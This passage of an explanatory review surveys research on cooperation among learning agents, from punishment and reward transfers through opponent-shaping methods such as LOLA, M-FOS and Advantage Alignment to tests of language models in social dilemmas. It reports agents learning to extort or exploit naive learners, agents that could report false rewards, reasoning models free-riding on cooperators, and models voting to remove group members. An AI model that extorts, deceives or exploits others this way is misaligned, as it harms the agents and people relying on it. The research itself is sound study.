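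Every arrangement led to cooperation when justified punishment brought the punisher a gain, and none did when it brought a loss. Everyone benefits if the threat of punishment deters defectors, but only the punisher bears the loss, so each agent does better to leave punishment to others. This is known as the second-order free-rider problem. Dasgupta and Musolesi had hoped that a better reputation, and the partners it attracts, would make up for this loss, but the agents did not learn to punish.

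The two versions differ only in the size of a reward that the researchers set, and this difference decided the outcome. The environment also determined which punishments were justified. The agents learnt to punish because they were rewarded for enforcing a rule they had not made, so the experiment supports the imposed view more than its decentralized punishment might suggest. Ostrom's fishers at Alanya needed no such reward, because a fisher who chased off an intruder got his own fishing spot back.

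In the groups where punishment was profitable and only the injured party could punish, agents often punished cooperators at first. Cooperation began to rise quickly only at about the 350th episode, after they had learnt to target defectors. As defectors became rare, agents had fewer chances to earn a reward by punishing them, and cooperation levelled off. Outsiders punished defectors more consistently at first and produced more cooperation, but they never entirely stopped punishing cooperators. Dasgupta and Musolesi think cooperation rose too fast for these agents to see enough defectors to learn to tell them from cooperators.

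The groups' ranking by number of cooperative moves was almost the reverse of their ranking by total reward. Groups with both kinds of punishment cooperated soonest and most, but had the lowest total reward because they had twice as many opportunities for mistakes that reduced it. Groups in which only the injured party could punish had the highest total reward, despite cooperating least.

### Rewards that agents pay each other

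Agents can also change each other's incentives by transferring reward. In a method called Learning to Incentivize Others, each agent learns how much reward to give others for their actions. Altmann and colleagues found that such agents cooperated in their prisoner's dilemma but did much worse when only the scale of the payoffs changed, because the rewards they had learnt to give suited the original payoffs.

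Fixed payments have the same problem. In another method, Mutual Acknowledgment Token Exchange (MATE), agents send each other tokens of a fixed value x. Altmann and colleagues show that for MATE to support cooperation, x must be at least P − S and at least (T − R)/3, where T, R, P and S are the temptation, reward, punishment and sucker's payoffs. A token of 1 is enough in the running example, but if all the payoffs grew fivefold, the token would have to be worth 5.

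Altmann and colleagues' own method, DRIVE, sets the transfer by comparing rewards. An agent that has done at least as well as it expected reports its reward to its neighbours. Each neighbour subtracts the reported reward from its own recent average and sends back the difference. With two agents, the first adds the difference to its reward and the second subtracts it. Suppose that in the running example a defector repeatedly exploits the same partner. It reports 3, the partner's average is −1, and the difference is −4. The defector ends up with 3 − 4 = −1 and the partner with −1 + 4 = 3. The transfer has swapped their payoffs:

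| | Other cooperates | Other defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Cooperate** | 2, 2 | 3, −1 |
| **Defect** | −1, 3 | 0, 0 |

Cooperating is now better whatever the other player does, and multiplying all the payoffs by the same positive number does not change that. But the full swap requires repeated exploitation, because the partner reports an average. If the pair has been cooperating and one agent defects once, the partner's average is still about 2 and the difference is about −1. The defector ends up with about 2, the same as if it had cooperated. If the pair has been defecting and one agent starts to cooperate, its own average is about 0 and it ends up with 2 instead of −1. DRIVE can therefore help learners out of mutual defection, which repetition alone does not do.

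In experiments with 20 runs each, Altmann and colleagues changed the payoffs during training. The payoffs rose steadily to five times their original size, shrank to about 2 per cent of it, increased in steps, or rose and fell. DRIVE agents kept cooperating in the prisoner's dilemma, the Coin Game and Harvest. Their cooperation dipped only when the payoffs came close to zero, and soon recovered. Cooperation among MATE agents dropped in every case but one, sometimes below that of naive learners, which made no transfers.

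DRIVE's agents learn how to act, but they neither learn the exchange rule nor choose whether to follow it. In this respect, DRIVE resembles Christoffersen and colleagues' contracts without the right of veto. The method also depends on agents reporting honestly. Altmann and colleagues acknowledge that an agent could send back false differences and so impose undeserved penalties. If all the agents stopped responding, mutual defection could return.

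A fixed payment rule avoids a problem for agents that must learn what to pay. A payment lowers the payer's reward immediately, but the benefit comes only after the recipient has learnt to behave differently. A naive learner is therefore likely to learn not to pay long before the payments have had time to work.

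## The view that agents must take each other's learning into account

Reciprocity, like a payment to another agent, is beneficial only after the other agent has learnt from it. An agent that returns cooperation and punishes defection gives its partner a reason to learn to cooperate. A naive learner treats its partner's current strategy as fixed, so it considers the immediate loss from each reply but not how the reply will affect what its partner learns. On this view, naive learners slide into mutual defection because they ignore this effect.

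Foerster, Chen and colleagues (2017), in *Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness*, tested naive learners in the iterated prisoner's dilemma. The payoffs were those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, minus 2. All scores from this game below have the 2 added back, so mutual cooperation is worth 1 per round and mutual defection 0. Each agent remembered one round, started with a random strategy and followed the exact gradient of its expected reward, with a discount factor of γ = 0.96. Over 50 runs, the agents averaged 0.02 per round. Short-sightedness and noisy estimates can't explain this failure, because the agents gave future rewards heavy weight and used exact gradients.

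Naive learning does not always fail, however. Geng and colleagues' Q-learners found win-stay, lose-shift, and *Advantage Alignment Algorithms* (Duque, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) cites a proof that Q-learners in self-play can find the same strategy if their initial estimates are optimistic. The claim that agents must account for each other's learning is therefore too strong as a general rule, though it is better supported for policy gradient learners that start at random.

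### What a naive learner leaves out

A small case in the running example shows what is missing. Suppose an agent cooperates with probability x after its partner cooperated and with probability y after its partner defected. The partner cooperates with probability q in every round. Ignoring discounting, their average payoffs per round are:

- agent: 3q − [xq + y(1 − q)]
- partner: 3[xq + y(1 − q)] − q

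The partner gains by raising q only if 3(x − y) is more than 1. It therefore learns to cooperate when the agent's probability of cooperating after cooperation exceeds its probability of cooperating after defection by more than 1/3.

A naive agent has no reason to create that gap. With q fixed, its payoff falls at rate q as x rises and at rate 1 − q as y rises, so the agent lowers both. If x, y and q all start at 0.5, x and y fall by the same amount in the first step. The agent still treats cooperation and defection alike, and the partner's next step is towards defection.

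### LOLA

Foerster and colleagues' method, Learning with Opponent-Learning Awareness (LOLA), adds the missing effect to the agent's update. Let θ₁ and θ₂ be the numbers that define the two agents' strategies, and let V₁ and V₂ be their expected rewards. A naive learner changes θ₁ by δ∇₁V₁, where δ is its step size and ∇₁ is the gradient with respect to θ₁. A LOLA agent goes through three steps instead.

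1. It predicts its partner's next update, assuming that the partner is a naive learner with step size η: Δθ₂ = η∇₂V₂.
2. It takes as its goal the reward it will get after that update, V₁(θ₁, θ₂ + Δθ₂). For a small update, this is roughly V₁ + (Δθ₂)ᵀ∇₂V₁.
3. It differentiates this goal with respect to θ₁. Because the partner's update depends on θ₁, the result has an extra term:

θ₁ ← θ₁ + δ∇₁V₁ + δη(∇₂V₁)ᵀ∇₁∇₂V₂

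The factor ∇₂V₁ measures how much the agent would gain from each change in its partner's strategy. The factor ∇₁∇₂V₂ measures how the agent's strategy alters the direction in which its partner learns. An agent that only predicted its partner's next strategy and chose the best reply to it would miss this effect. Baumann's planner uses a similar calculation to set payments, whereas a LOLA agent uses it to choose its own behaviour.

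In the small case above, the agent gains 3 − (x − y) for each unit by which q rises. Raising x makes the partner's learning more favourable to cooperation by 3, and raising y makes it less favourable by 3. With everything at 0.5 and η = 0.1, the agent's gradient has these parts:

| Probability of cooperating | Naive part | Effect through the partner's learning | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| After the partner cooperated (x) | −0.5 | +0.9 | +0.4 |
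| After the partner defected (y) | −0.5 | −0.9 | −1.4 |

The agent becomes more generous after cooperation and much less generous after defection. If δ is also 0.1 and the partner learns naively, the gap between x and y reaches 0.37 after two steps. From then on, the partner's gradient favours cooperation.

The extra term also gives agents a reason to keep retaliating. Tit-for-tat failed Geng and colleagues' test because a patient learner does better to overlook a defection than to retaliate. A LOLA agent takes into account that overlooking defections would teach its partner to defect. In the one-round donation game, however, the partner's gradient is −c whatever the agent does, so the extra term is zero and LOLA agents learn to defect, as other learners do.

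Pairs of LOLA agents averaged a reward of 0.94 per round in the iterated game. Foerster and colleagues put the probability that these agents played tit-for-tat at 81 per cent, compared with 20.8 per cent for naive learners. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), the researchers had not expected the agents to rediscover that strategy. When the agents had to estimate their gradients from sampled play, the probability fell to 66.4 per cent and the average reward to 0.83.

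A self-interested agent would also choose LOLA over naive learning. In a separate comparison, each learning rule earned the following amounts per round:

| | Partner is naive | Partner uses LOLA |
|---|---|---|
| **Naive learner** | 0.01 | 0.46 |
| **LOLA agent** | 0.72 | 0.96 |

LOLA earns more than naive learning whichever of the two the opponent uses, so the choice between them is not itself a dilemma. Foerster and colleagues also tried an agent that anticipates a LOLA update instead of a naive one. It earned 0.83 against a LOLA agent, less than the 0.96 it would have earned by using LOLA. They warned that methods other than gradient steps might still exploit LOLA.

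### From LOLA to M-FOS

LOLA needs the partner's parameters, which a real partner is unlikely to reveal. Foerster and colleagues also tested agents that had to infer them from observed moves in the Coin Game. In this game, taking a coin of the other agent's colour harms that agent. LOLA agents given the parameters took their own colour about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 60 per cent for those that inferred them. Naive learners took coins regardless of colour.

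Another weakness of LOLA is that it treats its partner as a naive learner, so two LOLA agents are wrong about each other. In the game of Chicken, for example, a driver who goes straight while the other swerves wins 1, but both lose 100 if neither swerves. Lu, Willi and colleagues (2022), in *Model-Free Opponent Shaping*, found that two LOLA agents averaged about −86, while two naive learners averaged about 0. Going straight teaches a naive partner to swerve, but two LOLA agents both go straight to teach each other this, so they usually crash.

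Several methods kept LOLA's approach and fixed parts of it. Duque and colleagues list SOS, which has formal guarantees of stability, COLA, which learns mutually consistent updates for both agents, and POLA, whose results do not depend on how the strategies are represented. None of them makes the agent look much further ahead, so *Opponent Shaping in LLM Agents* distinguishes them from methods that learn from experience how a partner's learning responds, the first of which was Lu and colleagues' M-FOS.

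M-FOS turns the partner's learning into an ordinary reinforcement learning problem in which each step is a whole match. The agent picks a strategy for the match and receives the total reward from it, and the partner then updates its strategy by whatever rule it uses. The agent learns by trial and error to maximize its reward over 100 matches, so it can accept a loss early on if the partner's later behaviour makes up for it. The agent needs no derivatives and no knowledge of the partner's learning rule. In the prisoner's dilemma it still observes the partner's current strategy, but in the Coin Game it sees only the results of play.

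Against a naive learner, M-FOS averaged 1.49 per round, well above the 1 that each player gets from mutual cooperation. It played tit-for-tat until the naive learner had become cooperative, then alternated between exploiting it and defecting outright. The naive learner averaged −0.14, although it could have got at least 0 by always defecting. It learnt in steps too small to find a good response before M-FOS changed strategy again.

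M-FOS also exploited LOLA, scoring 1.27 to the LOLA agent's −0.09, but this result depended on how M-FOS was trained. Lu and colleagues trained it with two search methods and reported the better score for each pairing. M-FOS exploited LOLA when trained with a genetic algorithm. When trained with a form of policy gradient, M-FOS cooperated with LOLA, and they scored 0.97 and 0.98 respectively.

Two M-FOS agents reached 0.99 with strategies close to tit-for-tat. Lu and colleagues had first trained them only against naive learners, then gradually replaced those partners with other M-FOS agents. They introduced this schedule to make training more stable, but later work suggests that it had a larger role.

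### Extortion

Extortion is a strategy that makes cooperating the other player's best reply while keeping the larger share of the gains. William Press and Freeman Dyson discovered in 2012 that a player in the iterated prisoner's dilemma can force a linear relation between the two players' average payoffs:

π₁ − P = χ(π₂ − P)

Here π₁ and π₂ are the average payoffs of the extortioner and its partner, P is the payoff for mutual defection, and χ is a number above 1 that the extortioner chooses. The extortioner's surplus over P is χ times the partner's, no matter how the partner plays.

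In the running example, P is 0. Suppose the extortioner cooperates with probability 0.6 after its partner cooperates and never after its partner defects. If the partner cooperates in a fraction q of all rounds, the extortioner cooperates in a fraction 0.6q in the long run. Their average payoffs are then:

- extortioner: 3q − 0.6q = 2.4q
- partner: 3 × 0.6q − q = 0.8q

This strategy therefore has χ = 3. The partner gets nothing by always defecting, 0.4 by cooperating half the time and 0.8 by always cooperating. A learner that optimises only its own reward will move towards full cooperation, although the extortioner then gets 2.4. Under strict tit-for-tat, full cooperation would give both players 2.

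Lu and colleagues believe that M-FOS was the first learning algorithm to find extortion. It did so against a partner that always gave the best reply to its next strategy, and so was never unprepared for a sudden change. M-FOS averaged 1.29 against this partner, and the two agents' payoffs lay close to a straight line. An agent that takes others' learning into account can therefore leave them with much less than an equal share, which is a risk for anyone whose agent learns naively.

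### How extortion can turn into cooperation

In *Multi-agent cooperation through learning-aware policy gradients*, Meulemans, Kobayashi and colleagues (2024) explain why agents that learn to extort may end up cooperating. They studied the donation game with b = 2 and c = 1, using exact rewards and strategies that remember one round.

The process begins when a learning-aware agent meets a naive one. The naive agent updates after every match, so the learning-aware agent can discover that some strategies make its partner more cooperative later. It learns to extort, even if it starts by always defecting. The two don't get stuck in mutual defection because the learning-aware agent can teach its partner to stop defecting.

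Two extortioners then push each other into cooperation. If both use the extortion strategy from the running example, they cooperate less and less, since neither ever cooperates after a defection, and both end up with a payoff of 0. But each now faces the incentive it used on naive learners. Cooperating lowers an agent's payoff by 1 but makes the other 60 percentage points more likely to cooperate in the next round, which raises its expected payoff by 1.8. Both therefore gain by cooperating more often. When Meulemans and colleagues took agents that had learnt to extort naive learners and trained them against each other, the agents became cooperative.

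Cooperation requires both pressures. In a mixed group, encounters with naive learners push learning-aware agents from defection towards extortion, and encounters with each other push them from extortion towards cooperation. Meulemans and colleagues found that mixed groups reached cooperation and that mutual defection was no longer an equilibrium, while groups of only learning-aware agents stayed in mutual defection.

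The difference comes from how often agents update. A learning-aware agent plays a long series of matches before it updates its own parameters, so it can watch a naive partner learn during the series. When two learning-aware agents play each other, neither updates during the series, so neither sees how its actions affect the other's learning. Each is then in the position of a naive learner, with a partner that changes between series for reasons it cannot observe. The schedule that Lu and colleagues used for M-FOS avoided this problem because their agents had learnt to shape naive partners before they met each other.

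Meulemans and colleagues then trained neural networks that remembered a whole series of matches. Naive learners in this setting update from many matches played in parallel. One action has only a small effect on the update, but the updated learner then plays in all the matches. The researchers' training rule, COALA-PG, credits an action with its effect on later rewards from all the matches. It needs no access to the partner's parameters, and the agents were not told what kind of partner they faced. In a mixed group, they cooperated with each other and extorted naive learners. The same network trained with the M-FOS rule ended up defecting, because that rule gives too much weight to the current match.

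The results were similar in a two-player version of Cleanup, the game with the polluted river. Agents trained with COALA-PG got naive partners to do more of the cleaning. When paired with each other, they shared the cleaning more evenly and disabled each other less often than agents trained with the other methods.

### Why LOLA should not look too far ahead

LOLA agents cooperate without any naive learners in the group, which seems to contradict this account. Meulemans and colleagues argue that each LOLA agent simulates a naive learner instead. It predicts its partner's update by starting from the partner's actual strategy and simulating a few naive learning steps.

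After one or two steps, the simulated partner is still very similar to the real LOLA agent, so the calculation includes both the reward for teaching a naive learner and the experience of facing another extortioner. After many steps, the simulated partner has moved far from the real one and behaves like any naive learner, so only the incentive to extort remains.

Experiments fit this explanation. LOLA agents cooperated when they simulated few steps but did badly when they simulated many. Meulemans and colleagues then froze a strategy trained with 20 steps and had a new naive learner adapt to it. The frozen strategy extorted the learner into unfair cooperation, so the LOLA agents had done badly because each was trying to extort the other, not because they always defected. The agents did better when they gave extra weight to the reward they earned against the partner's actual strategy.

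Two LOLA agents cooperate partly because they look only a short way ahead, which is one of the faults that M-FOS was meant to correct. An agent that better foresees how its partner will learn can shape that partner more effectively, but this leads to cooperation only if the agent also has to deal with partners it cannot easily manipulate.

### Working out the partner during a match

Earlier methods needed either an explicit prediction of the partner's updates or a division between fast naive learners and slow learning-aware ones. Weis, Wołczyk and colleagues (2026) avoided both in *Multi-agent cooperation through in-context co-player inference*. They trained agents with recurrent neural networks that could use the whole history of a 100-round match so far. The payoffs were again those of a donation game with b = 2 and c = 1.

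Each agent played half its matches against another learning agent and half against a fixed strategy drawn at random. A fixed strategy consisted of five probabilities of cooperating, one for the first round and one for each of the four possible outcomes of the previous round. The agents were not told which kind of partner they had. Weis and colleagues used two learning rules. One was a standard actor–critic method. The other trained a network to predict the course of play, and favoured actions that led to more reward in simulations of the next 15 rounds.

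Agents trained with either rule learnt to cooperate with each other across ten random seeds. When Weis and colleagues removed the random strategies, the agents ended in mutual defection. They also defected when they still met the random strategies but were told at the start of each match whether their partner was another learner or a random strategy, and which strategy it was.

Playing against a variety of random strategies taught the agents to identify a partner from its moves and adapt to it before the match was over. The strategies did not teach cooperation by example, because most were not responsive enough to reward it, and the agents learnt to defect against those that did not behave like tit-for-tat. An agent that adapts within a match can be extorted, because its partner can influence what it does later in that match. It acts as the naive learner within each match, but it can learn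 to extort others through slower changes to its network between matches.

An agent that is told who its partner is does not need to adapt during the match. It can play the best reply to a fixed strategy from the start, and it can develop a separate way of playing against other learners that never has to cope with unknown partners. When two such learners meet, neither adapts in a way the other could shape, so they defect.

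Weis and colleagues tested the steps of this explanation separately. Agents trained only against random strategies learnt to find the best reply during a match. When the researchers froze such an agent and trained a new one against it, the new agent learnt to extort it. Two of these extortioners then became more cooperative when they trained against each other, both within matches and from one match to the next. In this last step, agents using the actor–critic rule moved towards cooperation at first, but some pairs later fell back into defection.

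This work weakens the claim that cooperation requires a special learning rule. The actor–critic agents treat other agents as part of the environment when they update their networks, so they are naive learners by the usual definition. Their ability to respond to others and shape them comes from memory and varied partners. The result also supports the view that reward learning is enough in the right environment, if the environment includes the range of partners an agent meets in training.

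### Advantage Alignment

Duque and colleagues took a more direct approach. Their method, Advantage Alignment, keeps the ordinary policy gradient and changes only the score that tells an agent whether to repeat an action. That score is normally the advantage, which is the reward an agent expects after the present moves minus what it expected beforehand. Let A₁(t) and A₂(t) be the advantages of the agent and its partner at step t. The agent uses this score instead:

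A*(t) = A₁(t) + βγ · [Σ γ^(t−k) A₁(k)] · A₂(t), summed over all earlier steps k < t

- **A₁(t)** is the agent's own advantage from the present moves. Alone, it gives ordinary naive learning.
- **The sum in brackets** adds up the agent's past advantages, with recent ones counting most. It is positive if play has gone better for the agent than expected and negative if it has gone worse.
- **A₂(t)** is the partner's advantage. It is positive if the present moves are better for the partner than expected.
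- **β** says how strongly the partner's choices follow its expected rewards.

The signs of the last two factors decide whether the added term makes an action more or less likely:

| | The action helps the partner | The action hurts the partner |
|---|---|---|
| **Play has gone well for the agent** | More likely | Less likely |
| **Play has gone badly for the agent** | Less likely | More likely |

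This amounts to reciprocity. In the running example, suppose both players have been cooperating half the time at random, so that each expects 1 per round. Ignoring effects on later rounds, cooperating lowers the agent's present advantage by 1 and raises its partner's by 3, so it changes the score by −1 + 3βγS, where S is the sum in brackets. If the only earlier round was one of mutual cooperation, the agent received 1 more than expected. With γ = 0.9 and β = 1, S is then 0.9 and cooperating raises the score by 1.43. If the partner instead exploited the agent in that round, S is −1.8 and cooperating lowers the score by 5.86.

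Duque and colleagues derived the formula by assuming that each agent maximizes its own reward and is more likely to choose actions it expects to bring high reward. An agent can then influence its partner by changing how much reward the partner's actions bring. They also proved that, under certain conditions, LOLA's update contains a similar product of the two agents' advantages. Advantage Alignment computes this product without simulating the partner's update or computing second derivatives. It still needs inside information, because it uses the partner's rewards to estimate A₂.

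The added term is also provably zero at any equilibrium, so the method will not draw agents away from a cooperative equilibrium once they have reached it. For the same reason, it can steer learners that are still changing but cannot move agents that have fully settled on mutual defection.

In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, Advantage Alignment agents consistently learnt a strategy close to tit-for-tat. Duque and colleagues also tested the method in a seven-agent version of Harvest. Five copies of the trained agent played with two exploiters and scored 1.63, on a scale where random play scores 0 and an agent trained to exploit scores 1. No other method scored above 0.94. The researchers had picked the best of ten training runs, so a typical run may score lower.

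*Towards Sustainable Investment Policies Informed by Opponent Shaping* (Duque, Ciuca and colleagues, 2026) uses a version of Advantage Alignment for larger groups, which adds one such term for each other agent. Every term contains the same sum of the agent's own past advantages, so an agent treated badly by one member of the group becomes less helpful to all of them rather than to that member alone. The researchers applied this version to a simulation of companies and investors under climate risk, which became a clear social dilemma only after they made spending on climate protection 70 times as effective. In the modified simulation, Advantage Alignment produced more total wealth than standard learners, including those with added incentives for investors to favour green companies. Other researchers have applied the method to language models.

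### Discovering the update rule automatically

Researchers derived the update rules for LOLA and Advantage Alignment by hand. *Discovering Update Rules for Opponent Shaping in General-Sum Games* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes DUOS, a method in which a neural network learns the update rule. After each match, the network receives a summary of the agent's own experience. For each outcome of the previous round, the summary includes how often it occurred, how often the partner then cooperated and how much reward the agent got. The network then outputs how much to raise or lower the agent's probability of cooperating after each outcome.

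Lee and colleagues trained this network over many "lifetimes" of 100 matches, and the agent began each lifetime with a random strategy. At first, 40 per cent of its partners were copies of itself, 40 per cent were naive learners, and the rest almost always cooperated or almost always defected. The researchers later added partners trained to exploit the current rule. After training, the rule was fixed and the agent had no access to its partner's strategy, parameters or rewards.

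In the iterated prisoner's dilemma, the DUOS agent learnt to exploit naive learners. Both players began by cooperating in about half the rounds. After 50 matches, the naive learner cooperated in 92.9 per cent of rounds and the DUOS agent in 16.4 per cent. When Lee and colleagues repeated the test but froze the DUOS agent's strategy after the first match, the naive learner cooperated in only 14.1 per cent of rounds. The DUOS agent had therefore produced the naive learner's cooperation by changing its own strategy as its partner learnt.

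Two DUOS agents cooperated in 99.8 per cent of their final rounds, but this is weaker evidence of cooperation from self-interest than the result against naive learners, where the rule was trained on the agent's own reward alone. When copies met during training, Lee and colleagues credited each with the average of both agents' rewards. In the running example, each act of cooperation raises that average by 1 whatever the other player does, so the agents no longer face a dilemma.

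DUOS had the highest average score in a tournament over five games against M-FOS, naive learners and another shaping method. Lee and colleagues left Advantage Alignment out because their reproduction of it did not pass their checks, so the two methods have yet to be compared. DUOS also needs a new rule for most games to perform at its best. In the Coin Game, the network could only shrink an ordinary policy gradient step or reverse its direction. It learnt to leave the step almost unchanged, and the agent behaved like a naive learner.

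## The view that cooperation is inherited from human data

LOLA and its successors start from random strategies, so any cooperation they reach must come from training in the game. A large language model has already learnt from human writing, and its developers have tuned it to give answers that people approve of. On this view, the model acquires human habits of cooperation from that training and can use them without an authority or further learning. Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) set out this possibility in *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* before testing it. Earlier researchers had to teach reciprocity to small, untrained networks, whereas language models start with "human-like social norms".

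The best evidence for such a habit is cooperation that the payoffs cannot explain. Every learning rule described so far ends in defection when two self-interested agents play the prisoner's dilemma only once. In *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025), several models each played the one-round game 100 times. OpenAI's GPT-4o cooperated 95 times, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash 96 times and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet every time. *Strategic behavior of large language models and the role of game structure* quotes an older model, GPT-4, explaining why it cooperated in a one-time game between friends. Its reason was that the friends would have no later chance to repair their trust, so this one choice was a sign of what the friendship was worth. A self-interested player would treat the lack of later rounds as a reason to defect.

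A habit of this kind may not depend on incentives. *Static network structure cannot stabilize cooperation among large language model agents* reports that GPT-3.5 cooperated in about half of its rounds whether the benefit-to-cost ratio was above, equal to or below the number of neighbours, the threshold in Nowak's rule for networks. Not all models have the habit, since DeepSeek-V3 cooperated in only 3 of Li and Shirado's 100 trials. It also learnt from large amounts of human writing, so such writing is probably not enough by itself to produce the habit, and differences in later tuning may matter more.

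### Repeated games

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, tested GPT-4 and four other models, all since replaced, in ten-round games. In their prisoner's dilemma, each player scored 8 if both cooperated and 5 if both defected, while a lone defector scored 10 and its partner 0. GPT-4 began by cooperating, but after its partner defected once, it defected for the rest of the game, even against a program that cooperated in every later round.

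This is permanent retaliation. With these payoffs, it can sustain cooperation between self-interested players if the probability of another round is above 0.4. But GPT-4's use of the strategy does not seem to have depended on the prospect of future rounds. Akata and colleagues found that the model behaved no differently in the last round, or when they varied the probability that the game would continue. People often cooperate more when further rounds are likely.

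Small changes in the instructions greatly changed how GPT-4 played. When the researchers told it that its partner would defect once and otherwise cooperate, it defected in every round, which earned it the most points. When they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes, it began to cooperate again after a defection. They also had 195 people play against GPT-4. Asking the model to predict the person's move before choosing its own led to slightly more mutual cooperation, although the participants' scores in the prisoner's dilemma did not change significantly.

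GPT-4 did worse in the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which both players want to make the same choice but each prefers a different one. People often solve this by taking turns. GPT-4 kept choosing its own favourite even when its partner took turns, although from the fifth round it could correctly predict the partner's next move. Later models vary widely in this game. In *FAIRGAME* (2025), Claude 3.5 reached almost perfect coordination by the end of the repeated game, while Llama 3.1 405B remained largely uncoordinated.

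### Managing a shared resource

Two-player games test whether a model will give something up for a partner, and shared-resource games also test whether it can work out how much to give up. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti, Jin and colleagues, 2024) introduces GovSim, a simulation in which five copies of a model share a lake that holds up to 100 tons of fish. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took and then talk. The remaining fish double each month, up to 100 tons, but the lake collapses if the stock falls below 5 tons. The agents can catch 10 tons each indefinitely. If each takes 12 tons instead, the stock falls from 100 tons to 80 and then to 40, and the third month's catch empties the lake.

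Piatti and colleagues tested 15 models in this fishery and in two equivalent worlds, a pasture and a polluted river. The best, GPT-4o, kept the resource going for the full 12 months in 53.3 per cent of runs. Most never did so, and several exhausted the resource in the first month. Poor foresight seems to have been a major cause of these failures. Survival improved significantly when the prompt described what would happen if everyone took more than the sustainable amount. That information would help a selfish agent too, because an agent that empties the lake loses its own future catch. Conversation also reduced overuse by 21 per cent.

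Cooperation was fragile even among GPT-4o agents. Piatti and colleagues let four of them settle into a routine for three months, then added a fifth instructed to maximize its own profit. The survival rate dropped to 33.3 per cent. In some runs the original four persuaded the newcomer to take smaller catches.

Newer models manage a fishery better, at least when there is enough for everyone. Rehm (2026), in *Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?*, tested eight models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, in a harsher version of GovSim. Each agent needs 7 units of fish per round, and an agent that falls short and has no savings left is permanently eliminated. With a sustainable catch of 50 units and a total need of 35, the fishery lasted all 12 rounds in 72.5 per cent of runs, and in 52.5 per cent of runs it lasted with no agent starving. Most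 models scored zero in 2024, though the rules differ too much for a direct comparison.

Other researchers have given language models leaders, sanctions and contracts, whereas Rehm let the agents write their own laws as short computer programs and vote on them. With these laws, the share of runs in which the fishery lasted and nobody starved rose to 75 per cent, though the gain was no longer statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons. When the lake shrank until it could feed only four of the five agents, this share was zero without laws and 2.5 per cent with them. Agents often proposed laws to remove a member, then voted them down.

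The agents' votes depended heavily on how a proposal was presented. In a controlled test, the same removal law passed 8 per cent of the time when a preview named the agent it would remove, and 55 per cent when the removal would happen only in a later crisis. Adding one sentence to the prompt could raise agents' approval of their own removal from 2.5 per cent to 91 per cent. These models have therefore not inherited from people a fixed willingness to make sacrifices for the group.

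### Whether reasoning makes models less cooperative

Developers now train many models to work through a problem at length before answering. If cooperation is a habit, this extra reasoning might weaken it. Li and Shirado compared models with and without such reasoning in six single-round economic games, including the prisoner's dilemma and a four-player public goods game in which contributions doubled. The figures show how often each model cooperated in 100 trials of these two games.

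| Developer | Models compared | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods game |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | GPT-4o / o1 | 95 / 16 | 96 / 20 |
| Google | Gemini 2.0 Flash / Flash-Thinking | 96 / 3 | 100 / 2 |
| DeepSeek | V3 / R1 | 3 / 0 | 23 / 0 |
| Anthropic | Claude 3.7 Sonnet / with extended thinking | 100 / 96 | 99 / 93 |

The first three rows compare separately trained models, so reasoning may not be the only cause of the difference. The Anthropic row, which compares one model with its thinking on and off, shows only a small drop. Li and Shirado also had GPT-4o break its decision into steps, and with 15 steps its cooperation in the public goods game fell from 96 per cent to 33 per cent. The model wrote the steps itself, and in one trial the last step was to "ensure self-interest", so the procedure may have introduced a goal that was not in the game's instructions.

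The repeated game is more revealing than a single round, where defecting earns more anyway. Groups of four agents played ten rounds, knowing only that future interactions were uncertain. Groups of GPT-4o agents cooperated almost all the time and earned 3,932 points on average, while groups of o1 agents cooperated about 20 per cent of the time and earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 agents earned more than their GPT-4o partners by free-riding on them, and the GPT-4o agents cooperated less as the rounds went on. In groups with two of each, cooperation fell from 57.5 per cent at the start to below 50 per cent by the end.

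In *Corrupted by Reasoning* (Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues, 2025), seven agents played 15 rounds of a public goods game. In each round, an agent joined either a group whose members could reward and punish each other or a group without sanctions, then decided how many of its 20 tokens to contribute. When all seven were in one group, a contributor got back only 0.23 of each token it gave. Agents running Llama 3.3 70B, which is not a reasoning model, contributed 18.7 tokens on average, close to the 18.3 that people contributed in an earlier experiment. Agents running o1-mini contributed 5.4 on average, and gave 5 tokens or fewer 69 per cent of the time.

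The Llama agents kept up contributions differently from people, giving 0.06 punishments for every reward, compared with 1.66 for people. If the agents had simply copied human behaviour, they would have punished far more. Their tuning as helpful assistants might explain the preference for rewards, but the experiment did not test this.

More reasoning did not always reduce contributions. Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues ran OpenAI's o3-mini at three levels of reasoning effort, and its average contribution rose from 9.3 tokens at the lowest level to 11.1 at the middle level and 12.6 at the highest. The last figure comes from a single run, in which cooperation fluctuated. Gupta, Zhong and colleagues (2025) simulated a fishery in *The Role of Social Learning and Collective Norm Formation in Fostering Cooperation*. When fish grew back quickly, groups running the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 outlasted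 those running any of the other six models.

Rehm tested newer models and found that reasoning helped some members of a group survive at others' expense. In the lake that could not feed everyone, turning on extended reasoning raised the share of runs that finished without starvation from 2.5 to 27.5 per cent. In all eleven successful runs, the agents had removed at least one member. A starting reserve of 100 units led to the same percentage, but all five agents stayed in the group in ten of those eleven successful runs.

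One explanation for most of these results is that reasoning makes a model more likely to act on the incentives it can work out. This would lead it to defect in a one-round dilemma and to act decisively when a lake is about to collapse. Claude 3.7 Sonnet fits this explanation less well, since it kept cooperating in the one-round games with its reasoning on.

### What learning from reward does to the habit

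The models' parameters stayed fixed in all these experiments. Piche and colleagues instead tested what happens when language models keep learning from their own rewards in a dilemma. They trained small models from the Qwen, Llama and Gemma families with a policy gradient method common in language model training, and each agent played against a copy of itself.

One of the three games was a ten-round prisoner's dilemma that gave each player 3 for mutual cooperation and 1 for mutual defection. The researchers called the moves A and B to make the models less likely to recognise the game. In a second game, the agents divided hats, books and balls that were worth different amounts to each of them. Each agent asked for a quantity of every item, and if the two requests exceeded the supply, the agents received items in proportion to their requests.

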